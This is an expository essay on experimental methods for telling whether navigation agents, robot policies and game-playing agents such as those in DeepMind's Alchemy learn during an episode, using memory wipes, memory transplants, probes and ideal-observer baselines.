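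The researchers trained a recurrent network in 483 buildings for about 2 billion steps, rewarding it for getting closer to the goal and for arriving. Nothing in its design or training required it to make a map. They then tested it without reward in 18 new buildings, on 1,008 routes of up to 30 metres.

The agent reached the goal 95.1 percent of the time, with a path efficiency of 62.9 percent. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, averaged over all routes, with failures counted as zero. Wijmans and colleagues also tested Bug, a hand-written rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can go on. Given a hint about which way to turn at each wall, Bug always reached the goal, but its path efficiency was only 46 percent. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned a building's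 layout.

Every episode used coordinates centred on the agent's starting point, so even a building from training was unfamiliar to a blind agent. For comparison, the researchers trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. These agents memorised almost perfect routes and succeeded every time in that building, but never in a new one.

The researchers then shortened the main agent's memory by rebuilding its hidden state from only the most recent observations. With one observation, it almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average, so it was using information from much earlier in the episode. The failure with one observation would not be enough to show this, because the agent could just need its previous position to notice a collision.

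The figure of 1,000 steps is approximate. An agent with a shortened memory gets the same information as if the episode had begun somewhere else, and an agent that had really begun there might have acted differently. Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with short memories from the start, and these did better than the main agent with its memory cut to the same length. The longest memory they could feasibly train was 256 steps, which still didn't match the performance of an unlimited one.

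### Giving one agent's memory to another

The transplant test is based on an idea from a 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

In the version by Wijmans and colleagues, the first agent travels from a start to a goal in a new building. The researchers copy its final hidden state into a second agent of the same design, which then travels from the same start to the same goal. The second agent has its own weights and was trained to use such memories in the training buildings. It has never been in the test building, so any initial information it has about the layout must come from the transplant.

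The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the first. This 22-point difference overstates the memory's contribution. A better estimate is about 13 points, the gap between second agents with a transplanted memory and those that started with an empty one. Second agents with an empty memory still beat the first agent, scoring roughly 72 percent, partly because the researchers left out the 5 percent of routes on which the first agent never arrived. Those routes count as zeros in the first agent's score, and without them its efficiency would be about 66 percent.

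In another control, the researchers moved an untrained network with random weights along the first agent's path and used its memory instead. This memory was no more useful than an empty one. Both networks received the same inputs along the path, so the benefit depends on how the trained agent records its journey.

Such controls apply only to the conditions in which researchers measured them. In *MemTransfer* (2026), the advantage of having a summary of earlier experience shrank by 5.8 percentage points when agents began from a new starting point. Agents with the summary succeeded about as often from the new starting point as from the original one, so their results alone would not have shown the change. Agents without that experience did 7.1 points better from the new starting point.

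Transplanting an agent's memory can show more than wiping it. After a wipe, an agent may do worse only because it has lost its place or met unfamiliar inputs, and partial damage is just as ambiguous. Li and Liu halved their agent's success rate and doubled the length of its paths by disturbing the parts of its hidden state most closely related to its routes, but many kinds of interference can make an agent worse. An improvement in another agent that receives the memory in an unfamiliar building is much harder to explain unless the memory contains usable information about that building.

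The second agent's routes suggest what that information is. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62 percent of the first agent's paths included at least one detour that looped back on itself, and these detours averaged about 8 metres. The second agent skipped many of them. It was equally efficient when travelling from the goal back to the start, so it was not simply replaying a list of moves.

Wijmans and colleagues also report that the second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. On routes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second averaged 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 55 centimetres on the return journey. These distances are only one or two steps, so they are better evidence of cutting corners than of knowing about whole rooms the first agent had missed.

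The test needs a first agent that leaves room for improvement, so the researchers couldn't use it on agents with sight, which already took nearly the shortest path. It also shows only that a second agent, trained for the purpose, can use the information. To find out whether the first agent would use it on another trip, a tester can send that agent back to the start with its memory intact and compare the two trips.

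### Gains within an episode and gains carried over

An agent that improves over a long series of tasks may be learning within each task, carrying something over between tasks, or both. In *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-Time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by resetting their system before every task. The system follows written instructions in unfamiliar buildings, for example to find a particular room and fetch the soap from its sink.

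This system updates weights at test time, so it falls outside the definition of within-episode adaptation used here. Its main navigation network stays frozen, but a small added network that adjusts the action scores keeps learning. After each move, the system compares its new observation with the one implied by the frozen network's preferences, and uses the difference to propose a change to the small network's weights. It keeps the change only if the change also fits earlier moves that gave a clear signal. It never receives feedback on whether it has completed a task.

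Li and colleagues tested the system in two ways. In one, they restored the small network and all its stored records to their initial state before each instruction. In the other, they let everything carry over. (With carry-over, the whole test is one long episode in the terms used here, and each instruction is a trial.)

| Condition | Success rate (%) | Path efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network alone | 30.40 | 26.67 |
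| Learning, with a reset before each instruction | 32.62 | 28.41 |
| Learning, with everything carried over | 34.73 | 30.78 |

Learning within a single instruction raised the success rate by 2.22 points, and carrying the changes over to later instructions added another 2.11. Li and colleagues argue that the first gain can only come from learning during the instruction, because the reset removes everything learned earlier. This holds if the small network has no effect on the choice of actions before its first update. Part of the second gain arises because the system also learns from its decisions to stop. Stopping ends the task, so this learning can only help with later instructions.

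The same protocol would work for an agent with frozen weights if the tester reset the agent's memory before each task in one condition and kept it in the other. Without the reset condition, a tester who saw success rise from 30.40 to 34.73 percent could not tell that only about half of the gain came from learning within a single task.

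## OpenAI's robot hand: wiping memory and changing the physics

Unlike the navigation agents, a robot that handles objects has to find out how they behave as well as where they are, because it can't see how heavy a cube is or how easily its fingers slip. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) described an OpenAI system that manipulated a Rubik's Cube with one robot hand, and tested whether its network learned about the physics during a run. In simulation, they could wipe the network's memory or change the physics partway through, and repeat the experiment 10,000 times.

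### Training on a widening range of physics

An ordinary computer program works out which faces of the cube to turn, and the network only carries out the moves. A flip brings a different face to the top, and a rotation turns the top face by 90 degrees. The network is recurrent, and about twelve times a second it receives the next target and noisy estimates of where the hand's fingertips and the cube are. Its inputs don't include the cube's weight, the friction of the fingers or any similar physical property.

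OpenAI trained the network only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. No simulator matches a real hand exactly, so the researchers drew new physical properties at random for each training episode, a technique called domain randomization. If the ranges are wide enough, the real hand should be just one more variation. Developers usually set these ranges themselves, but Akkaya and colleagues had a program do it and called the method automatic domain randomization.

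The program starts from a single setting based on measurements of the real hand. It then repeatedly fixes one property, such as the cube's size, at the upper or lower limit of its current range and draws the other properties at random. After 240 tests at a limit, it averages the number of moves the network completed per episode. If the average is at least 20, the program moves the limit outward by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit inward. By the end of training, the cube's size varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (9.8 on Earth).

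Such training could produce either a cautious fixed policy that works tolerably everywhere or a network that identifies the current physics and adjusts to it. Akkaya and colleagues expected the second. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), OpenAI's public announcement of the work, gives their reasons: a network of limited size can't memorise a solution for every setting, and no single policy works in all of them.

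The real hand's performance doesn't show which of these the training produced, because a robust fixed policy might perform as well without learning anything. Over ten attempts, the best network completed an average of 26.8 out of a possible 50 moves, although it had never trained on a real hand. It also kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or poked the cube with a toy giraffe.

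Akkaya and colleagues hoped the network would adapt, but they call the adaptation emergent because they didn't reward it separately. The network received reward for bringing the cube closer to its target, plus 5 for each completed move and minus 20 for dropping the cube. The adaptation was still planned in the sense used here, since they designed the training to encourage it and chose a recurrent network because adapting requires memory.

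### Three interventions

Each simulated run was one episode of up to 50 flips. The flips aren't trials in the strict sense, because the cube stays where the last flip left it. After the 10th and the 30th flip, the researchers either wiped the hidden state, randomly drew new physics settings, or disabled a randomly chosen joint of the hand. They compared these runs with undisturbed runs and with runs in which a joint was disabled from the start.

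OpenAI's researchers expected a learning network to get faster over the first flips, slow down sharply after each intervention and then speed up again. They also expected failures to be most common at the start and just after an intervention.

In the undisturbed runs, the time per flip settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip had taken, and most failures came early. The interventions had these effects:

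| Intervention | What stayed the same | Time per flip | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wipe | Physics, position of hand and cube | Rose, though to well below the time of the first flip, then recovered | Stayed close to zero |
| New physics | Memory, position of hand and cube | Rose, then recovered | More common than after a wipe |
| Broken joint | Memory, the rest of the physics | Did not quite recover to the level of hands broken from the start | Rose sharply, then fell gradually |

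A separate set of 10,000 runs with rotations instead of flips gave comparable results.

Hands with a joint broken from the start kept improving over all 50 flips, although they never matched intact hands. Hands that lost a joint partway through never quite caught up with those broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the network may have stored some information that it could no longer revise, or that it had at least ten fewer flips of experience with the broken joint. A tester could distinguish these explanations by plotting both curves against the number of flips since the break. If lack of experience were the whole cause, the curves should match. A more mundane possibility is that some hands had two broken joints after the 30th flip, because the procedure broke a random joint at both marks, while the comparison hands had only one.

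### When hard cases drop out

Dropping the cube ends a run, which can make a fixed policy look as if it is learning. Suppose a network that never learns goes through 1,000 simulated runs. In half, the physics is easy, so each flip takes 4 seconds and the hand never drops the cube. In the other half, each flip takes 8 seconds and the hand drops the cube on one flip in five.

| Flip | Easy runs completing it | Hard runs completing it | Average time, all completed flips | Average time, only runs that reach flip 50 |
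|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 5.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 5 | 500 | 164 | 5.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 10 | 500 | 54 | 4.4 s | 4.0 s |
| 20 | 500 | 6 | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |

No run gets any faster, but the average over all completed flips still falls by 1.7 seconds, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.6, because the slow runs drop out. To avoid this, Akkaya and colleagues calculated times only from runs that reached 50 flips, so every point on the curve covers the same runs. Doing the same in the example makes the curve flat, as it should be for a fixed policy. But the curve then describes only the conditions in which the network could keep hold of the cube.

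The same remedy doesn't work for failures, because a run that reaches 50 flips contains none. In the example, the failure rate falls from 10 percent on the first flip to 2.4 percent on the tenth, again without any learning. OpenAI attributed the hand's early failures to having to adapt to the physical world while also solving the cube, but the loss of hard cases could produce the same pattern. It could also explain part of the recovery after a joint breaks. Hands that have lost an important joint soon drop the cube, so most of the remaining hands have lost a joint they can do without. The loss of hard cases can't explain the sudden rise in time per flip after a wipe, because the averages before and after the wipe come from the same runs with the same physics.

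Cumulative success rates carry a similar risk. In *Zeva*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm with a frozen policy a memory of how its earlier actions had changed the scene. The arm could retry a task from the same starting position, and an episode counted as a success once any attempt succeeded. The cumulative success rate in simulated kitchen tasks rose over four stages, from 26 to 45, 70 and 73 percent. Chen and colleagues present this rise as improvement through experience.

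This measure can only go up, and luck alone would raise it a long way. If every attempt had an independent 26 percent chance of success, the expected rates after one to four attempts would be 26, 45, 59 and 70 percent. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues describe the stages in one place as four attempts, and in another as selected milestones that aren't consecutive attempts. Luck would contribute more if there were more than four attempts, and less if some episodes were much harder than others. A clearer test would continue every episode through all its attempts, even after a success, and plot the success rate of each attempt separately.

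### What a wipe removes

Even among complete runs, the first flip isn't comparable with the later ones, because the cube starts in a random position and the hand may first have to get a good hold on it. By the tenth flip, the previous moves have left the cube in a convenient position, so even a fixed policy should be faster. Akkaya and colleagues use this to explain why the extra time per flip was much smaller after a wipe than at the start of a run. So only part of the 1.6 seconds comes from learning. The slowdown after a wipe is a better measure of what the memory contributed, because a wipe doesn't move the cube or change the physics.

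But a wipe also removes information about the cube's current state, which the network needs even if it learns nothing about the physics. The network receives positions but not speeds, so it has to compare several observations to tell how fast the cube is turning. It can also use earlier observations to average out noise. A network that used its memory only for these purposes would also perform worse for a short time after a wipe. It should recover within a few observations, although that might be enough to delay the next flip. A slowdown lasting several flips would be better evidence that the network had to learn the physics again. A wipe could also disrupt the network because the inputs are unfamiliar, since in training an empty memory went with a newly placed cube.

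Changing the physics avoids these problems but creates another. The new draw includes the cube's size, so a cube the hand was holding firmly may suddenly be too small for its grip. Any policy might fumble then, whether or not it had learned the old physics.

The best behavioural evidence for learning in these experiments comes from the hands with a joint broken from the start. They kept getting faster for all 50 flips, long after they should have found a good hold on the cube. The times come only from complete runs. A network that only tracked the cube's movement would be unlikely to keep improving for so long.

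### Swapping memories between runs

A tester could separate learning from tracking by replacing the network's memory with one from another run. Wijmans and colleagues transplanted memories between navigation agents for a related purpose. In simulation, the tester can save the simulator's state after the tenth flip and resume from it several times, each time with a different memory.

| Memory given to the network | Correct about the cube's movement | Correct about the physics | If the network only tracks movement | If it has learned the physics |
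|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | Yes | Yes | Normal speed | Normal speed |
| From a run with the same physics | No | Yes | Brief delay | Brief delay |
| From a run with different physics | No | No | The same brief delay | Longer delay |
| Empty | No | No | Brief delay | Longer delay |

The important comparison is between the two borrowed memories. Both come from ordinary runs, so they are more familiar to the network than an empty memory, and both are out of date about the cube's movement. If the network does better with the memory from a run with the same physics, it must be using information about the physics. The tester should choose donor runs in which the cube was in a similar position and the next target was the same, and average over many pairs.

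Two robot experiments from 2026 come close to this control, though both swap memories between tasks instead of between versions of the same task. In *RecastVLA*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a policy for robot arms that follow written instructions. Most of its weights are frozen, but a small network inside it serves as a memory and changes after every decision. This network normally resets to the same initial state at the start of each episode.

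The researchers tested four versions of this memory on 50 simulated tasks, with the same trained policy and the same starting scenes. The policy succeeded 72.4 percent of the time with its normal memory and 67.7 percent when they reset the memory before every decision. It succeeded 74.6 percent of the time when it started with the memory from a similar task, but 60.4 percent when it started with the memory from an unrelated task.

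The 14-point difference between the two borrowed memories must come from their contents. Performance was also worse with the unrelated memory than with one that was constantly reset. This suggests that when the physics changes, a network can suffer both because it lacks the right information and because it still acts on the wrong information. This may be why OpenAI's robot hand failed more often after a change in physics than after a wipe, although the sudden change in the cube could also explain it.

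But the memory's contents don't have to concern physics. Li and colleagues designed the memory to keep track of progress, for example whether the robot has already pressed a button that looks the same afterwards. A memory from an unrelated task may misrepresent how far the robot has got. To test for learned physics, the researchers would have to swap memories between runs of the same task that differ in friction, for example.

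OpenAI also trained a version of the policy without this memory, and it succeeded 61.7 percent of the time. The full policy beat it by 10.7 percentage points, but lost only 4.7 points when resets stopped its memory from building up. More than half of the advantage therefore doesn't depend on experience accumulated during the episode. Comparing only the two separately trained policies would have overestimated the value of that experience.

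Chen and colleagues replaced a real robot arm's stored records of what its actions had done with records from other tasks, chosen either as the closest matches or at random.

| Records available to the policy | Picking up a test tube | Pouring water |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 100% | 80% |
| Closest match from another task | 95% | 80% |
| Random record from another task | 55% | 45% |
| No memory | 65% | 45% |

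The last row comes from a separate test with 20 episodes per task. Random records were no better than no memory, while well-matched records were almost as good as the policy's own, so the benefit depends on what the records contain. But a well-matched record may have come from a similar stage of a similar movement, so this swap also doesn't show whether the policy has learned anything about the objects in front of it.

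### Looking for the physics in the hidden state

Akkaya and colleagues also checked whether the hand's hidden state contained information about the physics. They trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict from the hidden state whether a property such as the cube's size was above or below average. They then tested the probe on new simulated environments, where random guessing would be right half the time.

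At the start of a run, the probes did little better than guessing. Accuracy then rose to over 80 percent for cube size but stayed between 50 and 60 percent for mass. The researchers think the hand handles the cube too gently for its mass to matter much. Another network, which turned a solid block by tossing it around, held more information about mass.

A finer probe sorted cube size into eight equal ranges. In less than 5 seconds, about as long as the first flip took, its uncertainty fell from the 3 bits of a pure guess to about 2 bits. That is equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely ranges to four. The timing fits the behavioural results, because the network had this information by the time its flips became faster. It also suggests that information about cube size alone doesn't explain improvement that continues over many flips, as it did in hands with a broken joint.

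The researchers then compared four block-turning networks trained on increasingly varied physics. They measured variety as the average logarithm of the width of the ranges:

variety = (1/d) × Σ log(upper limit − lower limit),

where d is the number of properties. From the first network to the fourth, this rose from −0.881 to 0.305, so the ranges became about 3.3 times as wide on average. The accuracy of the cube-size probe rose with it, from 0.68 to 0.75, 0.79 and 0.83. That is what one would expect if varied training encourages a network to identify its surroundings. However, the networks with more variety had also trained for longer, the first for 0.64 days and the third for 13.76. And if the researchers tested each network on its own range of sizes, the wider ranges would have made the question easier, because more of the cubes would have been clearly large or small.

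A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but not that the network uses it. A larger cube holds the fingertips further apart, so any network that receives their positions may carry a trace of the cube's size in its hidden state. Probing an untrained network on the same inputs would show how much of this information comes from the inputs alone. The memory swap would test whether the information affects what the hand does.

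### Withheld memory, changing wind and missing legs

*Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) used a variant of the wipe on recurrent networks that control simulated robots with different bodies. The researchers held the hidden state at zero for the first 100 steps of each episode instead of wiping it once. The robots performed poorly during these steps, but the reward per step rose to its usual level once the networks could use their memory. Memory's contribution is easier to see this way than with a single wipe, because the network can't start to rebuild its memory straight away. But holding the memory empty also prevents the network from tracking movement, so the poor performance has the same two possible causes as the slowdown in the OpenAI hand.

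Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, tested a real four-rotor drone in changing wind. A recurrent network estimates the hidden conditions from the drone's recent movements and passes the estimate to the policy. After a familiar kind of disturbance, the drone recovered in about a second, roughly five times faster than with a method that keeps refitting a model of the physics. The researchers attribute this speed to recognition of the disturbance, so the result is weak evidence of how the drone would cope with an unfamiliar one.

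The most extensive of these newer tests are in *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025). They trained a single network to control walking and wheeled robots, using about 100,000 randomly generated bodies. The network isn't told which body it has, but it can draw on many seconds of experience, and it keeps its memory when the robot falls and starts again. It was trained to maximise reward over several such trials, so adaptation was an explicit aim here, as it was for RL².

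For their main test, Liu and colleagues set the range of physical variation to twice that used in training. They gave simulated robots different amounts of time to adapt, then measured how long they stayed upright in a 6-second run. Over 50,000 episodes per adaptation time, robots of all four body types stayed upright longer when they had more time to adapt. Robots that fell early still counted toward the average, so hard cases did not drop out. The starting positions are also comparable if each robot begins the measured run afresh, as it does in training.

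They also tested the network on simulated versions of ten existing robots that it hadn't trained on, scoring each robot's progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. The average was 0.96 with no time to adapt and 0.98 after 5 seconds, so most robots had almost no room to improve. A two-legged robot without ankles showed the clearest gain, from 0.87 to 0.96. A network that knew the robot's build but remembered only the last 64 steps, a little over a second, scored 0.07 on the same robot. A different type of recurrent network, trained in the same way, averaged only 0.37 across all ten, so memory and varied training weren't enough on their own.

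In tests on real robots, the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot while it was walking. It tipped forward at first but was walking on the other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. Another robot, with its lower legs cut off, stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds and then began to swing its thighs widely enough to move forward. The training bodies included neither case. A two-legged robot without ankles fell in its first trial and walked steadily by the third. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the network can adapt but not how often it does.

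In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues locked the wheels of a rolling robot, which switched to walking. When they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling, which makes it unlikely that the first switch was a coincidence. But a fixed rule could produce the same behaviour if it made the robot walk whenever its wheels failed to respond and roll whenever they turned freely. The slow improvement of the robot with shortened legs is harder to explain this way, because its behaviour changed while its body stayed the same.

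Liu and colleagues also recorded the network's internal activity while it controlled four kinds of humanoid robot. The activity was similar for all four in the first second but had separated into distinct clusters by the fifth. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's probes, because different bodies move differently and send different signals to the network. Those differences could produce the clusters even if the network had learned nothing about its body. The researchers report no memory wipe or swap during a run. Clearing the memory of the robot with shortened legs after it had learned to walk would show whether it goes back to stepping on the spot.

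## Alchemy: comparing agents with an ideal observer

For a two-armed slot machine, a tester can calculate what a perfect learner would earn and see how close an agent comes. No such comparison was available for OpenAI's robot hand, so a tester can't tell how much more it could have learned. DeepMind built a game that is far richer than a slot machine but still allows a similar calculation for a reference learner. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) tested two strong agents on this game. Both earned about half of the reference learner's score, and neither showed any appreciable sign of working out the game's hidden rules.

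### The game

Each trial starts with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron on a table. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each shows its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The player drops a stone into the cauldron to collect its current value. An episode has ten trials, each with new stones and potions.

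The hidden rules, called the chemistry, determine what each appearance is worth and what each colour of potion does. They stay the same for all ten trials of an episode, and the game draws new ones for the next episode. A chemistry can be pictured as a cube with one possible appearance at each of its eight corners. One corner is worth 15 points, its three neighbours 1 point each, the next three −1 each, and the opposite corner −3. A potion moves a stone along an edge of the cube, and potions of one colour move stones in the same direction, for example from small to large. The six colours form three fixed pairs with opposite effects, so green always does the reverse of red. In some chemistries, edges are missing, so a potion has no effect on certain stones, and a stone may need a detour to reach the best corner.

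There are 109 possible arrangements of edges, 48 ways to assign effects to the potion colours, and 32 ways to match appearances to corners:

109 × 48 × 32 = 167,424 chemistries.

The agents trained on the 3D version for 4.44 million episodes, enough to meet each chemistry about 27 times on average. The test episodes were therefore not strictly held out. But nothing on the table shows which chemistry applies, so an agent still has to find out by experiment.

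### Three reference agents

The ideal observer tracks every chemistry that fits what it has seen, updating their probabilities as the Bayesian learner did with two arms. It then searches all possible actions and outcomes for the action with the highest expected reward by the end of the current trial. Its score shows how well an agent can do if it knows how the game works but has to discover the chemistry.

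The oracle runs the same kind of search, but it is given the chemistry from the start. Its score shows how many points the available stones and potions allow. Three stones at 15 points each would give 45 points per trial and 450 per episode, but the oracle averages only 288.5 because the potions can't always bring every stone to the best corner. The ideal observer averages 284.4, so starting without the chemistry lowers its score by only about 4 points.

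The ideal observer doesn't plan beyond the current trial, because planning for a whole episode would take too much computation. A player that planned further ahead might score higher by giving up points early to learn something useful for later. The oracle's score also puts a limit on this gain of at most about 4 points, since no player can beat the oracle on average.

The random heuristic picks a stone at random and dips it in random potions until the stone is worth 15, then drops it into the cauldron and picks another. When the potions run out, it puts any stone with a positive value into the cauldron. It reacts only to the values it can see and needs no memory, so it is a fixed policy. Its score shows how many points a player can earn without understanding the chemistry.

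Wang and colleagues compared these references with two agents named after their training methods. V-MPO used a transformer, a network that can access a stored stretch of its history, and IMPALA used a recurrent network. Both could carry information from one trial to the next. The researchers froze the weights and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | Average score per episode | Share of the distance from heuristic to ideal observer |
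|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
| V-MPO | 156.2 | 8% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| IMPALA | 140.2 | −4% |

The last column divides an agent's lead over the heuristic by the ideal observer's lead over it. For V-MPO, this is 10.5 ÷ 138.7, or about 8 percent. Measured from zero, V-MPO's score is 55 percent of the ideal observer's, but the heuristic reaches 51 percent without learning anything.

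Even the 8 percent might not come from learning, because the heuristic isn't the best fixed policy. For example, it still dips a stone worth 1 point when only one potion is left, while a more cautious rule might take the point.

The ideal observer scores only 4 points less than the oracle. Even if it lost all 4 points in the first trial, it would earn about 25 points there and 29 in each later trial. Most of its learning must therefore happen within the first trial, so a return curve plotted by trial number can't show it. An agent that learned almost perfectly would have a nearly flat curve, and the heuristic's curve would also be nearly flat but half as high.

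### Potions used and uncertainty left

Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at how the agents played, comparing the number of potions each used in the first and tenth trials. A player that knows the chemistry can go straight to the potions it needs, so learning should reduce the count. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first. V-MPO used more than the ideal observer in the first trial, and its count had not fallen by the tenth.

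Another measure is the uncertainty that remains about the chemistry, given everything the agent's actions have revealed. The researchers calculate it as the logarithm of the number of chemistries still possible.

We can work out a small version by hand. Suppose the tester knows which appearance belongs to which corner and that no edges are missing, but doesn't know what the potions do. There are six ways to match the three colour pairs to size, colour and shape, and each pair can point in either of two directions. That gives 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possibilities, or log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 bits of uncertainty. The agent now takes a small, blue, round stone and dips it three times.

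| Potion | Effect on the stone | Possibilities left | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 48 | 5.6 bits |
| Green | Small to large | 8 | 3 bits |
| Yellow | Blue to purple | 2 | 1 bit |
| Turquoise | Round to pointy | 1 | 0 bits |

Three dips are enough to work out all six colours because learning what one colour does also reveals what its opposite does. A dip that changes nothing is informative too. If the green potion had left the stone unchanged, green would have to make stones small, blue or round, since the stone was already all three. That would leave 24 possibilities, or 4.6 bits of uncertainty, and repeating the same dip would not reduce it.

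The calculation uses only what happened on the table. An agent that made these three dips by accident and forgot them at once would also score 0 bits, so the score measures what an agent could have learned, which may be more than it did learn. The calculation is also slightly simplified, because the logarithm of a count equals the uncertainty only when all possibilities are equally likely. They aren't in the full game, where the complete cube is one of 109 arrangements of edges but appears in a quarter of all episodes.

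V-MPO revealed the chemistry effectively through its dips, but it kept using too many potions and scoring poorly. Wang and colleagues conclude that it failed to use information it had uncovered inadvertently. Its score alone couldn't have distinguished this from a failure to explore.

They also tested whether V-MPO used the potion pairs. They wrote two artificial players that learned about the chemistry as they played, only one of which was programmed with the fact that colours come in opposite pairs. The player without this information predicted V-MPO's choices better, as it did for the random heuristic. This is consistent with the other results, though here too a good fit doesn't reveal the mechanism.

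### Locating the failure

An agent might fail at Alchemy because it can't perceive the stones accurately, plan a sequence of dips or infer the chemistry. Wang and colleagues separated these explanations by making the game easier in one respect at a time. They trained new agents for each version, so the results show what the same agent design can learn with help, not what the original agent knew.

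They began with a symbolic version, in which the agent receives a list of the stones' and potions' features and names the stone and the container to put it in. V-MPO scored 155.4, no better than in 3D, so poor vision and clumsy movement can't be the whole explanation. In 3D, the agents had needed initial training on a single fixed chemistry, with extra rewards, to score above zero. The symbolic result also removes the suspicion that this training caused the poor scores by teaching bad habits, because the symbolic agent played just as badly without it.

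Next, the researchers gave the agent the full chemistry as an extra input. In the symbolic version, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's, so it could plan well enough once it knew the rules. This agent didn't reduce its potion use over the episode either, because it was efficient from the first trial. Steady potion use is therefore a sign of failure only when the score is also low.

In a version that gave the agent less information, the extra input listed only the chemistries that were still possible given its experience so far. The ideal observer keeps this same list, which the agent would otherwise have had to work out from its own memory. The score was slightly lower than with the full chemistry but still far above the original, and potion use fell between the first and last trials. The agent could therefore act on incomplete knowledge and adjust as that knowledge improved, but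 without the extra input it failed to infer the possible chemistries from its history of dips.

The same extra inputs helped less in 3D, perhaps because the agent had to make much longer sequences of movements, or because it couldn't connect the information with what it saw. Adding the symbolic list of stones and potions to the 3D images raised the scores of agents with the extra inputs close to the ideal observer's, even though the movement sequences were as long as before. The difficulty was therefore in connecting the chemistry with the images.

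The last change, which affected only training, gave the network side tasks (auxiliary losses), such as reporting how many stones had each feature and how many potions there were of each colour. In the symbolic version, an agent trained this way approached the ideal observer's score with no extra input during the test, and both its potion use and the remaining uncertainty fell over the episode. The network's design and memory were therefore adequate for the task, but training on reward alone hadn't led it to use them. Training the network to predict the chemistry itself helped less, perhaps because that is about as hard as playing the game well.

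The original V-MPO agent had a memory, and its developers trained it on a family of tasks chosen to reward learning within the episode. It still learned a strategy that ignored the hidden structure, and that strategy scored well enough to look like partial success.

### Agents that learned the chemistry

A much smaller agent later came close to the ideal observer. AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, trained a recurrent network on a single graphics processor. They gave it a separate store of past dips, which they emptied after each episode. The agent averaged 272.85 in the symbolic game, 92 percent of the way from the heuristic's score to the ideal observer's.

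During training, the researchers penalised the new agent for futile dips and certain other mistakes. Without these penalties, it scored 236. They also let the agent choose potions by colour. In the original symbolic game, an agent picks a potion by its position in a list, so the same choice may mean pink in one trial and orange in the next. When the researchers restored the original actions, the score fell to about 156, almost exactly V-MPO's result.

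DeepMind's side tasks had also made the network count potions by colour. Both remedies encouraged the network to treat potions of the same colour alike wherever they were on the table, which suggests that the original agents failed at this early step. Neither experiment tests that explanation directly.

Several results show that the successful agent learned during the episode. When the researchers kept its record of past dips empty, its score fell from 272.85 to 168.88. The version with the original coding lost only about 5 points in the same test, so it had hardly been using its record. As with other memory wipes, the unfamiliar input could account for some of the larger drop. But the agent still beat the heuristic by 23 points with an empty record, so it hadn't simply broken down.

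Its behaviour also changed between the first trial, when it made many dips that had no effect, and the last, when more of its dips raised a stone's value. The ideal observer shows the same shift, while the heuristic plays both trials the same way.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then counted futile dips that the agent could have avoided by reasoning from what it had already seen. For example, if a red potion has turned a round stone pointy, red will do nothing to a stone that is already pointy. If an orange potion has made a small stone large, yellow must make stones small, so it will do nothing to a small one. The ideal observer never makes these mistakes. The agent made fewer than the heuristic did, but still many of both kinds. It had learned what individual potions did without drawing all the conclusions that the rules allow. Its high score didn't reveal this because a futile dip wastes a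 potion but leaves the stone unchanged, which often doesn't lower the score.

Language models have also played the game, with no training on it beyond whatever their general training contained. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with frozen weights, all since superseded, on a text version. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored significantly higher than the heuristic, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not. No model improved significantly across trials, measured as the average score on the last five trials minus the score on the first.

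They attribute Gemini's flat result to learning that had already happened in the first trial. The ideal observer's curve is nearly flat for the same reason, so comparing first and later trials is a poor test of a strong player. Ten episodes per condition were also too few to rule out modest gains.

When each model wrote a summary after every trial and then worked from the summary instead of the full record, all the models except o4-mini now improved significantly over the episode. Gemini also cut its potion use much more than the others did, although its already high score rose only a little.

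Sawyer and colleagues changed the chemistry after the tenth trial without telling the models. With summaries and some hints about the rules, Gemini and Claude performed worse at first and then returned to their earlier level. GPT-4o had improved well before the change but afterwards did no better than the heuristic. Without summaries and hints, the performance of Gemini and Claude collapsed too. A model that learns one chemistry may thus be unable to replace it with another, and whether it succeeds can depend on the form in which it stores its memories.

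### When an ideal observer is available

Like the Bayesian learner whose arms were swapped, DeepMind's ideal observer assumes that the rules stay the same throughout the episode. If the chemistry changed without warning, some potion would eventually have an effect that was impossible under every chemistry the observer still considered possible, and the observer would have none left. The oracle avoids this problem if the tester updates it with the change. Sawyer's team used the oracle's score as their scale.

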